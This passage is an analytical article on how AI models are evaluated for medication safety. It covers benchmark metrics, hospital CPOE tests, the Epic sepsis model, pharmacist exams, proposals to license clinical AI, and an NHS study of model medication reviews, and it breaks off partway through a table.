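This omission helps a program that flags every order without checking any of them. Its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is 0%, and its F1 score is 622 / (622 + 181) = 77.5%.

### PsiBench

The split of 311 unsafe and 181 safe orders comes from PsiBench, a benchmark published in June 2026 in *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Experts in clinical pharmacology wrote its 492 scenarios, and their work also underlies an annual test that more than 2,000 US hospitals use. In April, the researchers ran each of 40 models from ten companies three times on every scenario.

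| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Program that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 78.5% | 92.3% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 89.8% | 63.2% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 6.1% | 81.8% | 0% |

The lowest F1 score, 78.5%, is only one point above that of a program that flags every order. The lowest F1 score, accuracy and specificity could all belong to one model that flagged every unsafe order and 170 of the 181 safe ones. The three models with 100% sensitivity all had a specificity below 25%.

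OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest F1 score, but its lead over OpenAI's o3 was 0.1 points, which is too small to rank one above the other. If o4-mini also had the highest accuracy, it missed about 10 unsafe orders and wrongly flagged about 40 safe ones.

The researchers also score the models on three tiers of scenarios. The Discrimination tier contains 50 orders that could kill the patient and 48 harmless "deception" orders. The Operational tier contains the other 394 scenarios, of which 261 have serious but not fatal dangers and 133 are safe. The Attribution tier tests whether the model names the right kind of danger in all 311 unsafe orders. These orders already appear in the other two tiers, which together use all 492 scenarios, although the abstract describes the three tiers as non-overlapping.

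Scoring the tiers separately is useful because a good average could hide missed fatal orders. But the tiers' F1 scores are not directly comparable, because each tier has a different mix of safe and unsafe orders. For this reason alone, a program that flags every order would score 67.6% on the Discrimination tier and 79.7% on the Operational tier. The Attribution tier has no safe orders, so a model could flag every order correctly without recognizing the danger. It therefore also has to give the reason.

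### The hospital test behind it

The Leapfrog Group, a US organization that rates hospitals, runs the annual test. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Staff enter 10 to 14 invented patients into the hospital's live record system. A prescriber then enters a set of test orders and records any warnings. The score is the share of unsafe test orders that set off a correct alert. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare for particular ones.

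Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark for error-checking software at detecting 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. Prescribers must also enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through a system with such software.

Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) lists eight categories of test order. Seven contain dangerous orders, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, or the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a patient with severe kidney failure. The eighth, Excessive Alerts, contains drug combinations for which the software should not interrupt the prescriber, such as the blood pressure drugs hydrochlorothiazide and captopril, which doctors often combine on purpose. PsiBench counts its 41 scenarios of this kind as safe.

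None of the eight categories specifically covers a dose that is too low or a needed drug that nobody ordered. A system could therefore pass without being able to detect the reduced cefepime dose left in place after dialysis begins.

All 40 models in PsiBench had a sensitivity well above 60%, including those that flagged nearly everything. They might still not pass Leapfrog's hospital test, because it also includes orders that should produce no warning. If a hospital reports warnings for these, Leapfrog publishes its result as "Incomplete Evaluation" and bars it from retaking the test for 120 days.

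Ordinary hospital software misses many unsafe orders. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores for 112 hospitals that took the test in 2017 or 2018. The hospitals' systems caught 98% of the orders that conflicted with an allergy, but only 32% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis and 31% of those unsuitable for the patient's age. Language models might help most with these last two checks, since diagnoses are often recorded in doctors' notes that fixed rules cannot process.

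A hospital's choice of settings can matter more than the product it buys. Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that produces alerts, scored 94% when Co and colleagues tested it with every alert switched on. The 358 hospitals that used it had yearly average scores between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019. In one group of 16 hospitals that used the same record system and drug database, scores in 2024 ranged from 26% to 89%.

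Two of the paper's five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span. The 94% also warrants the same caution as a high sensitivity in PsiBench. Switching on every alert catches more unsafe orders, but the score does not measure how many needless alerts this adds. Hospitals switch alerts off partly to avoid needless ones. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for drug orders in each hospital at least once a year.

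In one cited study, hospitals had 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every 5% increase in their test score. This suggests that the test measures something important, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. If the pattern held over three such increases, injuries would fall by more than 80%.

### The same program on a ward

In PsiBench, 63% of the orders are unsafe. On a real ward, far fewer would be. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 orders are unsafe, and that a program has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, almost the same as in the first table:

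| | Unsafe orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 1,960 | 2,150 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7,840 | 7,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value falls from 89% to 190 / 2,150 = 8.8%, and the F1 score from 92% to 16%. The program has not become worse at recognizing unsafe orders, but there are now 49 safe orders for every unsafe one, and it wrongly flags a fifth of them. The general formula is:

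positive predictive value = sensitivity × *u* / (sensitivity × *u* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of orders that are unsafe. The positive predictive value would be 35% if *u* were 10% instead of 2%, and 2.3% if *u* were 0.5%.

The negative predictive value is 7,840 / 7,850 = 99.9%. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because 98% of the orders are safe, so a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

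Henry and colleagues are therefore right that hospitals need to know the predictive values, but a benchmark cannot provide them because its mix of orders differs from a hospital's. It can provide the sensitivity and specificity, which a hospital can combine with its own estimate of the share of orders that are unsafe to calculate the predictive values. This still assumes that the benchmark's orders are as easy to judge as the hospital's. If many of the safe orders on a ward are obviously safe, the real specificity will be higher than the benchmark's.

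At least half the alerts in the example would be correct only if the program raised no more than 190 false alerts among the 9,800 safe orders. That requires a specificity of about 98%, but the highest specificity in PsiBench was 81.8%.

### Alerts that clinicians override

The program in the example raises an alert on more than one order in five, and 91% of the alerts are false. Clinicians already override alerts from older software at similar rates. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* cites three studies with override rates of 53.6%, 87.6% and 93%. A 2006 review cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* found rates from 49% to 96%.

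Even careful clinicians can have a high override rate. In the example, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still override 91% of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* lists low specificity among the usual reasons for overriding. Seeing too many irrelevant alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss important alerts along with the irrelevant ones.

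Alert fatigue can make a less sensitive program the safer choice. If tired clinicians override 90% of alerts, whether true or false, they will act on only 19 of the 190 true ones, and 181 of the 200 unsafe orders will go ahead. A second program that flagged 70% of unsafe orders and 1% of safe ones would raise 140 true alerts and 98 false ones. If clinicians acted on 80% of the true alerts because most alerts were now correct, they would correct 112 unsafe orders, almost six times as many. These response rates are invented, but the example shows why a hospital also has to measure how its staff respond to alerts.

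### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

A hospital could avoid some needless alerts by having pharmacists check only a model's low-confidence answers. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

To measure calibration, testers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the percentage of its answers that were right. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 400 answers with 70% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The gaps are 15 and 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, which here is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points.

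Good calibration alone is not enough. A program that gave every order on the example ward a 2% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated, but no one could use it to find the unsafe ones.

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), a Yale study, examined GPT-4o's confidence in decisions about deprescribing, which means stopping drugs that may do a patient more harm than good. The researchers gave the model 81 rules from published lists such as the Beers criteria, along with the records of 92 emergency patients aged 65 or over, who were taking 626 oral drugs in total. GPT-4o first looked for rules that covered each drug, then used the patient's notes and test results to decide whether to recommend stopping it. Medical students did the same, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

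GPT-4o was good at finding a relevant rule, with a positive predictive value of 83% and an F1 score of 86%. It was much worse at applying the rules: only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct, and the F1 score fell to 58%. In one case, it suggested stopping a blood thinner in a patient who had recently had a clot. In another, it recommended stopping a diuretic without having the blood results the rule required.

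The negative predictive value was 93% at both steps, but this is weak evidence of skill at deciding which drugs to stop, because most of the drugs did not need stopping. The physicians also reviewed only the cases where GPT-4o and the students disagreed, so any wrong answer that GPT-4o and the students both gave stayed in the reference answers.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked GPT-4o to state it, and they ran each question five times and combined the answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones. With the second method, GPT-4o's confidence in its decisions on stopping drugs never fell below 54.5%. In the main test, fewer than half of its recommendations to stop were right, so even 54.5% would have been too high on average for those recommendations.

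Letting the model pass its least confident cases to a human raised the F1 score for these decisions from 62% to at most 73%. This helps a little, but the model was confident in many of its wrong answers. A newer model may not solve the problem, since GPT-5-chat reported high confidence on every potassium case but often got the dose wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already seen the risk of relying on a vendor's figures for a predictive model. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 for the program. The area under the curve is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

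In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the program missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

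The gap came largely from the reference answers. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A program can do well on such a test by recognizing patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, when an alert is least needed. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

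Doctronic states that its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time. If doctors approved 97 of every 100 renewal requests, a program that approved all of them would also agree 97% of the time. Without knowing how many requests doctors refused, and how many of those the system also refused, readers can infer little about safety from the figure.

Outside tests sometimes confirm a vendor's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of several Epic programs. The sepsis model averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. But Epic's program for predicting patient deterioration averaged 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own data. Hospitals could not have known which of Epic's figures to trust without outside tests of both programs.

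Epic has since released a better sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

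The program separated patients with and without sepsis best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it had an area under the curve of 0.92 and a positive predictive value of 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the area under the curve was lower, at 0.85, but the positive predictive value was higher, at 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alerts. A threshold for flagging unsafe drug orders would probably need the same local testing.

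### Where the comparison breaks down

A model that predicts sepsis can be scored on whether the patient develops it, even if doctors argue about the definition. A language model's advice on fifteen drugs has no such single outcome. One answer may correctly identify an interaction, suggest a bad replacement and leave out a needed blood test.

Specificity is almost meaningless when a model writes the orders itself. Suppose a hospital stocks 1,000 drugs, a patient needs four, and the model orders four others. The model has correctly left out 992 of the 996 drugs the patient does not need, so its specificity is 99.6%. Its F1 score, which ignores the drugs correctly left out, is zero. F1 is therefore better for scoring lists of drugs, as in RxEval.

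A table of flagged and unflagged orders also counts an alert as true even when the model's recommendation is harmful. An alert on the reduced cefepime dose is useful if it makes the pharmacist look again, even if the stated reason is wrong. If the model recommends reducing the dose further, it has flagged the right order, but following its advice would make the patient's treatment worse. Both answers count as true alerts. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) also reports high sensitivity but a much lower share of fully correct reviews.

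To keep the comparison, pharmacists could judge whether each order a model writes needs to be changed before they release it. This gives a simple error rate that a hospital can compare with its own prescribers' rate. A second model could then check the orders, and the measures in the table would apply to that model. If 200 of 10,000 orders were unsafe and the second model caught 95% of them, ten would remain. More would remain if both models had learned the same mistakes.

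### Weighting errors by harm

None of these measures reflects how much harm an error could do. For a program that raises alerts, a hospital can start by deciding how many needless alerts it would accept to prevent one unsafe order. If that number is *k*, the value of the program compared with having no alerts is:

value = true alerts − false alerts / *k*

On the example ward this is 190 − 1,960 / *k*, assuming clinicians act on the true alerts. The program is worth having only if *k* is above about 10. Flagging every order would catch the last ten unsafe orders but add 7,840 false alerts, so it would be better than the program only if *k* were above 784. Researchers who assess predictive models use a version of this calculation called net benefit.

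The right value of *k* depends on how much harm the order could cause. A hospital might accept a thousand needless alerts to prevent a death, but not five to prevent a mild stomach upset. It can therefore use a low threshold for the most dangerous orders and a high one for the rest. Leapfrog Group recommends blocking the few orders that are never acceptable, such as an injection of the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid, so that the prescriber cannot override the warning.

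For orders that a model writes, testers can weight each kind of error, as Wang and colleagues do in CSEDB on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice of scale can change which model scores better. Suppose that in 1,000 orders model A makes 40 minor errors and one that could kill, while model B makes 10 minor errors and four that could kill. If a minor error counts as 1 penalty point and a potentially fatal error as 5, B scores better, with 30 points against 45. If a potentially fatal error counts as 100, A scores better, with 140 against 410. A scores better whenever a potentially fatal error counts for more than ten minor ones.

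A severity scale that stops at 5 may be too narrow for drug orders, because few clinicians would consider a potentially fatal overdose only five times as bad as a non-standard abbreviation. No scale is obviously right, so testers can publish the number of errors at each severity level and let hospitals apply their own weights.

Evaluators can also report the worst errors separately, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for them. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* singles out prescribing errors that could cause serious harm and reports that pharmacists working with a model identified them more accurately. Leapfrog lists the potentially fatal test orders that a hospital's system failed to flag. In 2018, hospitals using Medi-Span caught an average of 81% of such orders, compared with 66% of unsafe orders overall.

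A hospital could refuse any model that misses even one potentially fatal order. It would also need to set a minimum specificity, because the rule alone favours models that flag everything. The test would need to be large too. PsiBench has 50 potentially fatal orders, and a model that caught all 50 could still plausibly miss up to about 6% of similar orders in practice.

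## Comparison with the exams and credentials of pharmacists and prescribers

A hospital that hires a pharmacist relies on credentials that other institutions have already checked, and doesn't usually measure how many unsafe orders that person misses. Language models have now passed several of the exams required for those credentials, but the credentials also have other requirements.

### What a credential consists of

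A critical care pharmacist in the United States first earns a Doctor of Pharmacy degree, usually after four years of professional study with placements in hospitals and pharmacies. To get a state licence, the graduate must pass the North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination (NAPLEX) and, in most states, an exam on pharmacy law. Many then work under supervision as residents for two years, the second in critical care. The Board of Pharmacy Specialties certifies pharmacists who have enough training or experience and pass a further exam. They must renew the certificate every seven years.

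State law and the hospital also define what a pharmacist may do without asking a doctor. One hospital might let pharmacists reduce a cefepime dose when a patient's kidneys fail, but not choose a different antibiotic. A patient can sue a pharmacist personally over a serious error, and the state board can suspend or revoke the pharmacist's licence.

In the UK, medical students have to take a separate exam in prescribing, the Prescribing Safety Assessment. Irfan, Al-Bajari and colleagues (2026), who ran a preparation course for the exam, write in *RadPulse* that it covers eight skills. Candidates' tasks include writing prescriptions, finding faults in existing ones, calculating doses and deciding what to tell patients. They may consult the British National Formulary during the exam, as they would at work.

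*Prescribing competency assessment for Canadian medical students* describes a shorter Canadian version whose questions had been through a modified Angoff procedure, a common way to set pass marks. Judges estimate what share of barely competent candidates would answer each question correctly, and the average becomes the pass mark. If the estimates for three questions were 90%, 60% and 30%, the pass mark would be 60%. The pass mark therefore reflects what the judges expect of a new doctor who will work under supervision, not a judgment about what error rate is safe for patients.

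### How models score

GPT-4 passed three practice papers for the British assessment in 2024. *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Prescribing Safety Assessment* reports average scores of 85.7%, 78.7% and 66.3%, against pass marks of 63%, 60.5% and 60%. GPT-4 scored 77.7% on a fourth paper, which had no official pass mark. Students revise from these papers, so some of the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

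In April 2026, Huang, Sun and Liu gave five models all 480 questions from China's 2024 pharmacist licensing exam, asking each question once (*A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, 2026). The pass mark is 60%. The models scored between 72.5% and 89.6% overall, and each scored above 60% in all four subjects. Their lowest subject average was 76.5%, in pharmacy law. They averaged 90% on questions about a described case but 69% on questions with several right options, where a missing or extra choice earns nothing. The exam had only 40 questions of each kind.

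The researchers looked for signs that the models' training data included exam questions. No model could reproduce any of 30 sampled questions, and a web search found no complete copy of the exam. Individual questions could still have been in the training data. The study compares the models with the pass mark, not with human candidates' scores.

Yang, Hu and colleagues did have human scores for 120 of their critical care questions, which third-year pharmacy students had answered in a course. They separated questions that test recall of a fact from those that apply knowledge to a simple patient case:

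| | All questions | Recall | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy students | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 65% | 84% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4 with worked examples and a majority vote over five runs | 74% | 93% | 69% |

The students did almost equally well on both kinds of question, while ChatGPT-4 did much worse on the application questions. That model dates from 2023. The newer models scored 90% on the Chinese case questions, which suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least on multiple-choice questions.

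ChatGPT-4's answers also varied more between runs on application questions than on recall questions. The researchers numbered the four options from 1 to 4 and calculated the variance of the answers, which was 0.15 for application and 0.08 for recall. This measure is crude because a switch from the first option to the fourth counts nine times as much as a switch from the first to the second, although the order of the options is arbitrary. Llama2-13b had the lowest variance of the five models but answered only 41% of all the questions correctly.

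### RxBench: pharmacists and models on the same questions

RxBench, the benchmark by Yang, Bian and colleagues, tests models on the pharmacist's job of reviewing prescriptions. It has 1,150 multiple-choice questions with one right option, 230 with several, and 879 short-answer questions in which the model must find what is wrong with a prescription and suggest a correction. The questions come from eight textbooks for clinical pharmacists, and four experienced pharmacists reviewed them.

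The benchmark sorts errors into 14 types:

- **Choice of drug:** no valid reason for the drug, a contraindication, a known allergy, an unsuitable patient group, off-label use (outside the drug's approved uses), or a better drug available
- **How the patient receives it:** wrong dose or schedule, form or route, timing, or diluting fluid
- **Combinations:** an interaction or incompatibility, or two drugs that do the same thing
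- **Paperwork:** no record of a required allergy test, or a prescription that breaks the formal rules

None of the types covers a drug that the patient needs but nobody prescribed.

The researchers tested 18 models released between November 2024 and mid-2025. Accuracy on the single-answer questions ranged from 50.9% for Baichuan2-13B to 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1. On questions with several right options, it ranged from 16.5% for Baichuan2-13B to 63.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

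For the human comparison, 27 pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question exam drawn from the benchmark. Their ranks were pharmacist, senior pharmacist and principal pharmacist.

| | One right option (51 questions) | Several right options (10 questions) | Short answer (39 questions, score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 83.3% | 22.4% | 0.245 |
| Principal pharmacists | 90.2% | 23.3% | 0.322 |
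| Best model for each format | 94.1% (Grok-4) | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.431 (Gemini-2.5-Pro) |

Yang, Bian and colleagues conclude that leading models often exceed human experts. Weaker models, such as Baichuan2-13B and GPT-4o, scored below all three ranks of pharmacist on the short-answer questions. The lead on single-answer questions is also small, since Grok-4 got 48 of 51 right and the principal pharmacists averaged 46. The gap on questions with several right options is very large but is based on only ten questions. No model reached 64% on the full set of 230, so these ten may have been unusually easy for models. Choosing the best of 18 models after seeing the results also favours models that scored well by chance.

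The exam conditions favored the models. The pharmacists had two hours, an average of 72 seconds per question, including the short-answer questions. They also had no reference books, which a pharmacist at work would check when unsure about a diluting fluid.

The short-answer scores are the hardest to interpret. The most senior pharmacists in these hospitals scored only about one third, more likely because of the scoring rule than because they lack competence. An answer that names the wrong error type scores zero, whatever remedy it suggests. For example, a prescription for metformin in a patient with failing kidneys could count as an unsuitable patient group or as a contraindication, and a pharmacist who spotted the danger but chose the wrong one of these labels would score zero. The models had the definitions of all 14 error types in their prompts, which would be a large advantage if the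 pharmacists did not have the same list.

When the researchers trained a mid-ranking model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 further short-answer cases, its score rose by nearly 30% and it came first in that format. Some of this gain may come from better pharmacy knowledge and some from familiarity with the expected answers. RxBench is good evidence that the leading models of 2025 knew textbook rules at least as well as hospital pharmacists working from memory, but much weaker evidence about whether models or pharmacists review prescriptions better.

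### The competition prescriptions

The researchers who ran the Chinese licensing exam also gave five models prescriptions from a national competition for pharmacists. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, used 100 prescriptions from ten specialties, containing 270 problems in all. The models had to list every problem without any options to choose from. They got credit for a problem only if they also gave the right reason. The two tests took place in the same week of April 2026:

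| Model | Licensing exam, correct answers | Competition, problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 89.6% | 70.4% |
| Doubao | 89.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek | 87.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| ChatGPT | 72.5% | 45.2% |

Even Kimi missed 80 of the 270 problems. Doubao scored within a point of Kimi on the exam but found far fewer problems in the prescriptions, so a hospital choosing between them by exam score would not have known about this difference. On average, the models found 78% of the wrong forms and routes but only 41% of the drugs that did not fit the diagnosis. Recognizing such a drug requires some understanding of the patient's illness, while a wrong route is often visible in the order itself.

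The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because finding a problem unprompted is harder than picking an answer from a list. Pharmacists would probably also score lower on the competition, but the study has no human scores. The study also did not penalize false alarms, so a model that listed every conceivable problem would have had an advantage.

Huang and colleagues argue that Kimi falls far short of dedicated prescription review software, which they say achieves more than 95%. They did not run such software on these prescriptions. In Leapfrog's test, the software used by American hospitals caught a much smaller share of the unsafe orders.

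The exam study lists the ChatGPT model as ChatGPT 5.4, while the competition study lists it as GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, although the researchers ran both tests on the public website within days of each other. Either they tested two different models or one of the names is wrong. Either way, the ChatGPT row cannot show how one model's performance changes between the tests.

### From passing an exam to being fit to practise

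An exam result means more for a person than for a model because there is other evidence of the person's competence, while the model has only the score. Someone who passes a pharmacy exam has also spent years on a degree and on placements, where teachers would probably have noticed if the student could not read a chart or never phoned a doctor about a doubtful order. The exam samples the student's knowledge, and the degree and placements cover skills that the exam leaves out.

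Exam writers also design questions with human weaknesses in mind. They seldom test whether a candidate would invent a tablet strength or accept "tablecillin" as a real drug, because hardly any candidate would. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that models failed some questions their students found easy, and that the questions the students struggled with were not necessarily hard for the models. A set of questions that covers pharmacy well enough to test people may therefore miss a model's weaknesses.

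Testers can give a model far more cases than any human candidate could sit. If a model makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of serious errors is roughly 3/*n*. A perfect score on 480 questions would still be compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, or one in 160. With 30,000 cases, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. Testers can also repeat a case with only the allergy or the kidney function changed, which would be tedious to do with people. They can write cases that test many of the other skills too, for example by leaving out a blood result to see whether the model asks for it.

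This answers much of the objection if the cases resemble those the model will be used for. Thirty thousand textbook prescriptions would give more precise scores than 480 but leave the same gaps. Each case also needs a dependable reference answer. A missed weakness has larger consequences in a model than in a pharmacist, because one pharmacist's misunderstanding affects that pharmacist's patients, while a model repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

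### Proposals to license clinical AI

Several groups have proposed giving AI the other parts of the credential too. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue for licensing it much as states license clinicians. The University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute sets out the parallels in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*:

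| Part of the credential | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Exams | Technical tests of each competence |
| Supervised training | A supervised pilot in an accredited health system |
| Scope | A list of approved functions and patient groups, with the degree of autonomy for each |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital committee that sets local limits and can switch the model off |
| Renewal | Updated benchmarks every year, with reports of clinical performance |
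| Discipline | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or loss of the licence, and a public database of disciplined models |
| Liability | The supervising clinician and institution for riskier functions, and the developer as autonomy increases |

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a stricter exam in *JAMA* in April 2026. A model would have to match or beat the median of recent candidates on all three steps of the US physician licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams, Bergman explains in Penn LDI's interview *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* puts average human accuracy at roughly 78%, 82% and 76% on the three steps. The model would then see patients under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before getting a licence for one setting. A new federal office would renew the licence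 every year or two. Bergman's example is a rural clinic where the model takes histories and recommends next steps but does not prescribe without a clinician.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want generative AI health tools to go through exams, a residency-like period and recertification. They would consider a public-private national board to certify the tools, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on a similar idea. The test would cover the finished product that people use, not the underlying model alone, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This would avoid confusion over which version of ChatGPT was tested. One possible standard is the performance of a median clinician (Digital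 Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the agency does not discuss how developers should set the acceptance criteria.

Some proposals would go further and make AI its own type of provider. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US states, would create a licensed class of autonomous AI providers. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license informational and autonomous systems separately, and states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

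Opponents think that a licence would lead patients to expect something that software cannot deliver. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) states, "No software application holds a medical license." It adds that no AI system takes on a professional's ethical duties and that AI companies are trying to avoid the liability that clinicians bear. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association, calls for model legislation to stop the federation from enabling independent licences for AI.

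A law could partly answer the liability objection by making developers pay for their models' errors. But a model would still lack a pharmacist's personal reason to be careful, which is that an error could end their career. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are sympathetic to licensing in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, but they call liability a "thorny question" and doubt whether medical boards could easily acquire the expertise to judge AI.

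People disagree more sharply about supervision. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said that physicians have to stay in the loop. In *JAMA* the same week, Emanuel and colleagues argued that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. Chevon Rariy, who sits on an FDA advisory committee, wants to keep human oversight but told Craven that tired clinicians cannot realistically audit every output. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, clinicians and their hospitals would still be liable for the riskier functions.

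A supervised trial period avoids some of this, because the intensive checking lasts only until the model performs well enough to be given more autonomy. But a short trial can miss rare serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the first 250 renewals that physicians review for each group of medicines in Utah could all be safe even if the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error. If the developer then updated the model, the licensing body would have to decide how many of those cases still counted.

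## Evidence from real patient records and from tools in use

Most proposals to license clinical AI include a supervised trial with patients, but few researchers have tested models even on patients' records. A review cited by Normand and colleagues found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Most of the others used exam questions or invented cases, whose writers choose which facts to include. A real record can contain hundreds of irrelevant entries and still lack essential information.

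### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand and colleagues, several of whom work for the British government, tested a model on records from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They released the study in December 2025, and according to Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026), *npj Digital Medicine* has since published it.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It received each patient's coded history in date order, but no doctors' notes and no drug reference. It had to list any problems with the patient's medication and propose a specific remedy.

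The records covered 2,125,549 adults. From a test group of 200,000, the researchers picked 300:

- 100 patients whose records matched a known sign of hazardous prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma
- 100 patients without such a sign but of similar age and sex, with a similar number of drugs and recent contacts with their practice
- 100 other patients without such a sign, half of whom the model had flagged

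The researchers dropped 23 of the 300 patients, mostly because of poor data. One experienced clinician reviewed each of the remaining 277 with the model's answer on screen, marking incorrectly identified problems, missed problems and wrong remedies.

The researchers had first tried to take the correct answers from the patient records. They gave up because the share of drugs that changed within three months of a medication review was almost the same whether the review was coded as finding a problem (30.8%) or finding none (30.2%).

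| | Patients |
|---|---|
| **Clinician found a problem** | **206** |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
| Model also got all the problems right | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right remedy | 71 |
| **Clinician found no problem** | **71** |
| Model left the patient unflagged | 59 |

The model had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%, but its answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Those 130 include the 59 patients for whom it correctly did nothing. Among the 206 patients with a problem, its answer was fully correct for 71, or about a third.

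The sensitivity is probably too high, because the clinician could record a miss only by finding a problem in a long record after reading that there was none. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. The model again flagged patients it had flagged the first time in 96.4% of runs, but it left the other patients unflagged in only 62.9%. From those rates, they calculated that the model should agree with the clinician on about 88% of patients. The clinician agreed with the answer on screen for 95.7%, which suggests that seeing it swayed some of the verdicts.

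The specificity is also unreliable. At the same rates, another run would flag about 22 of the 59 patients the model had correctly not flagged, which would cut the specificity to just over half.

Patients in general practice are also healthier than those in this sample. In an estimate for the wider population, 41.5% of patients had a problem and the model flagged 46.3%. If it flagged the same share of all 2.1 million adults, clinicians would have almost a million patients to review.

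### Why most of the failures were of context

One failure involved a frail 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure and kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The model treated all four as missing and advised restarting them. The clinician judged that stopping them was a suitable part of her end-of-life planning. Restarting them might be right for a fitter patient, and might well be the correct answer to an exam question.

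Another case involved a 56-year-old woman with high blood pressure who took two perindopril tablets every morning, one of 2 mg and one of 4 mg. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and recommended a single 6 mg tablet. There is no 6 mg tablet, so she needed both to reach her dose.

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
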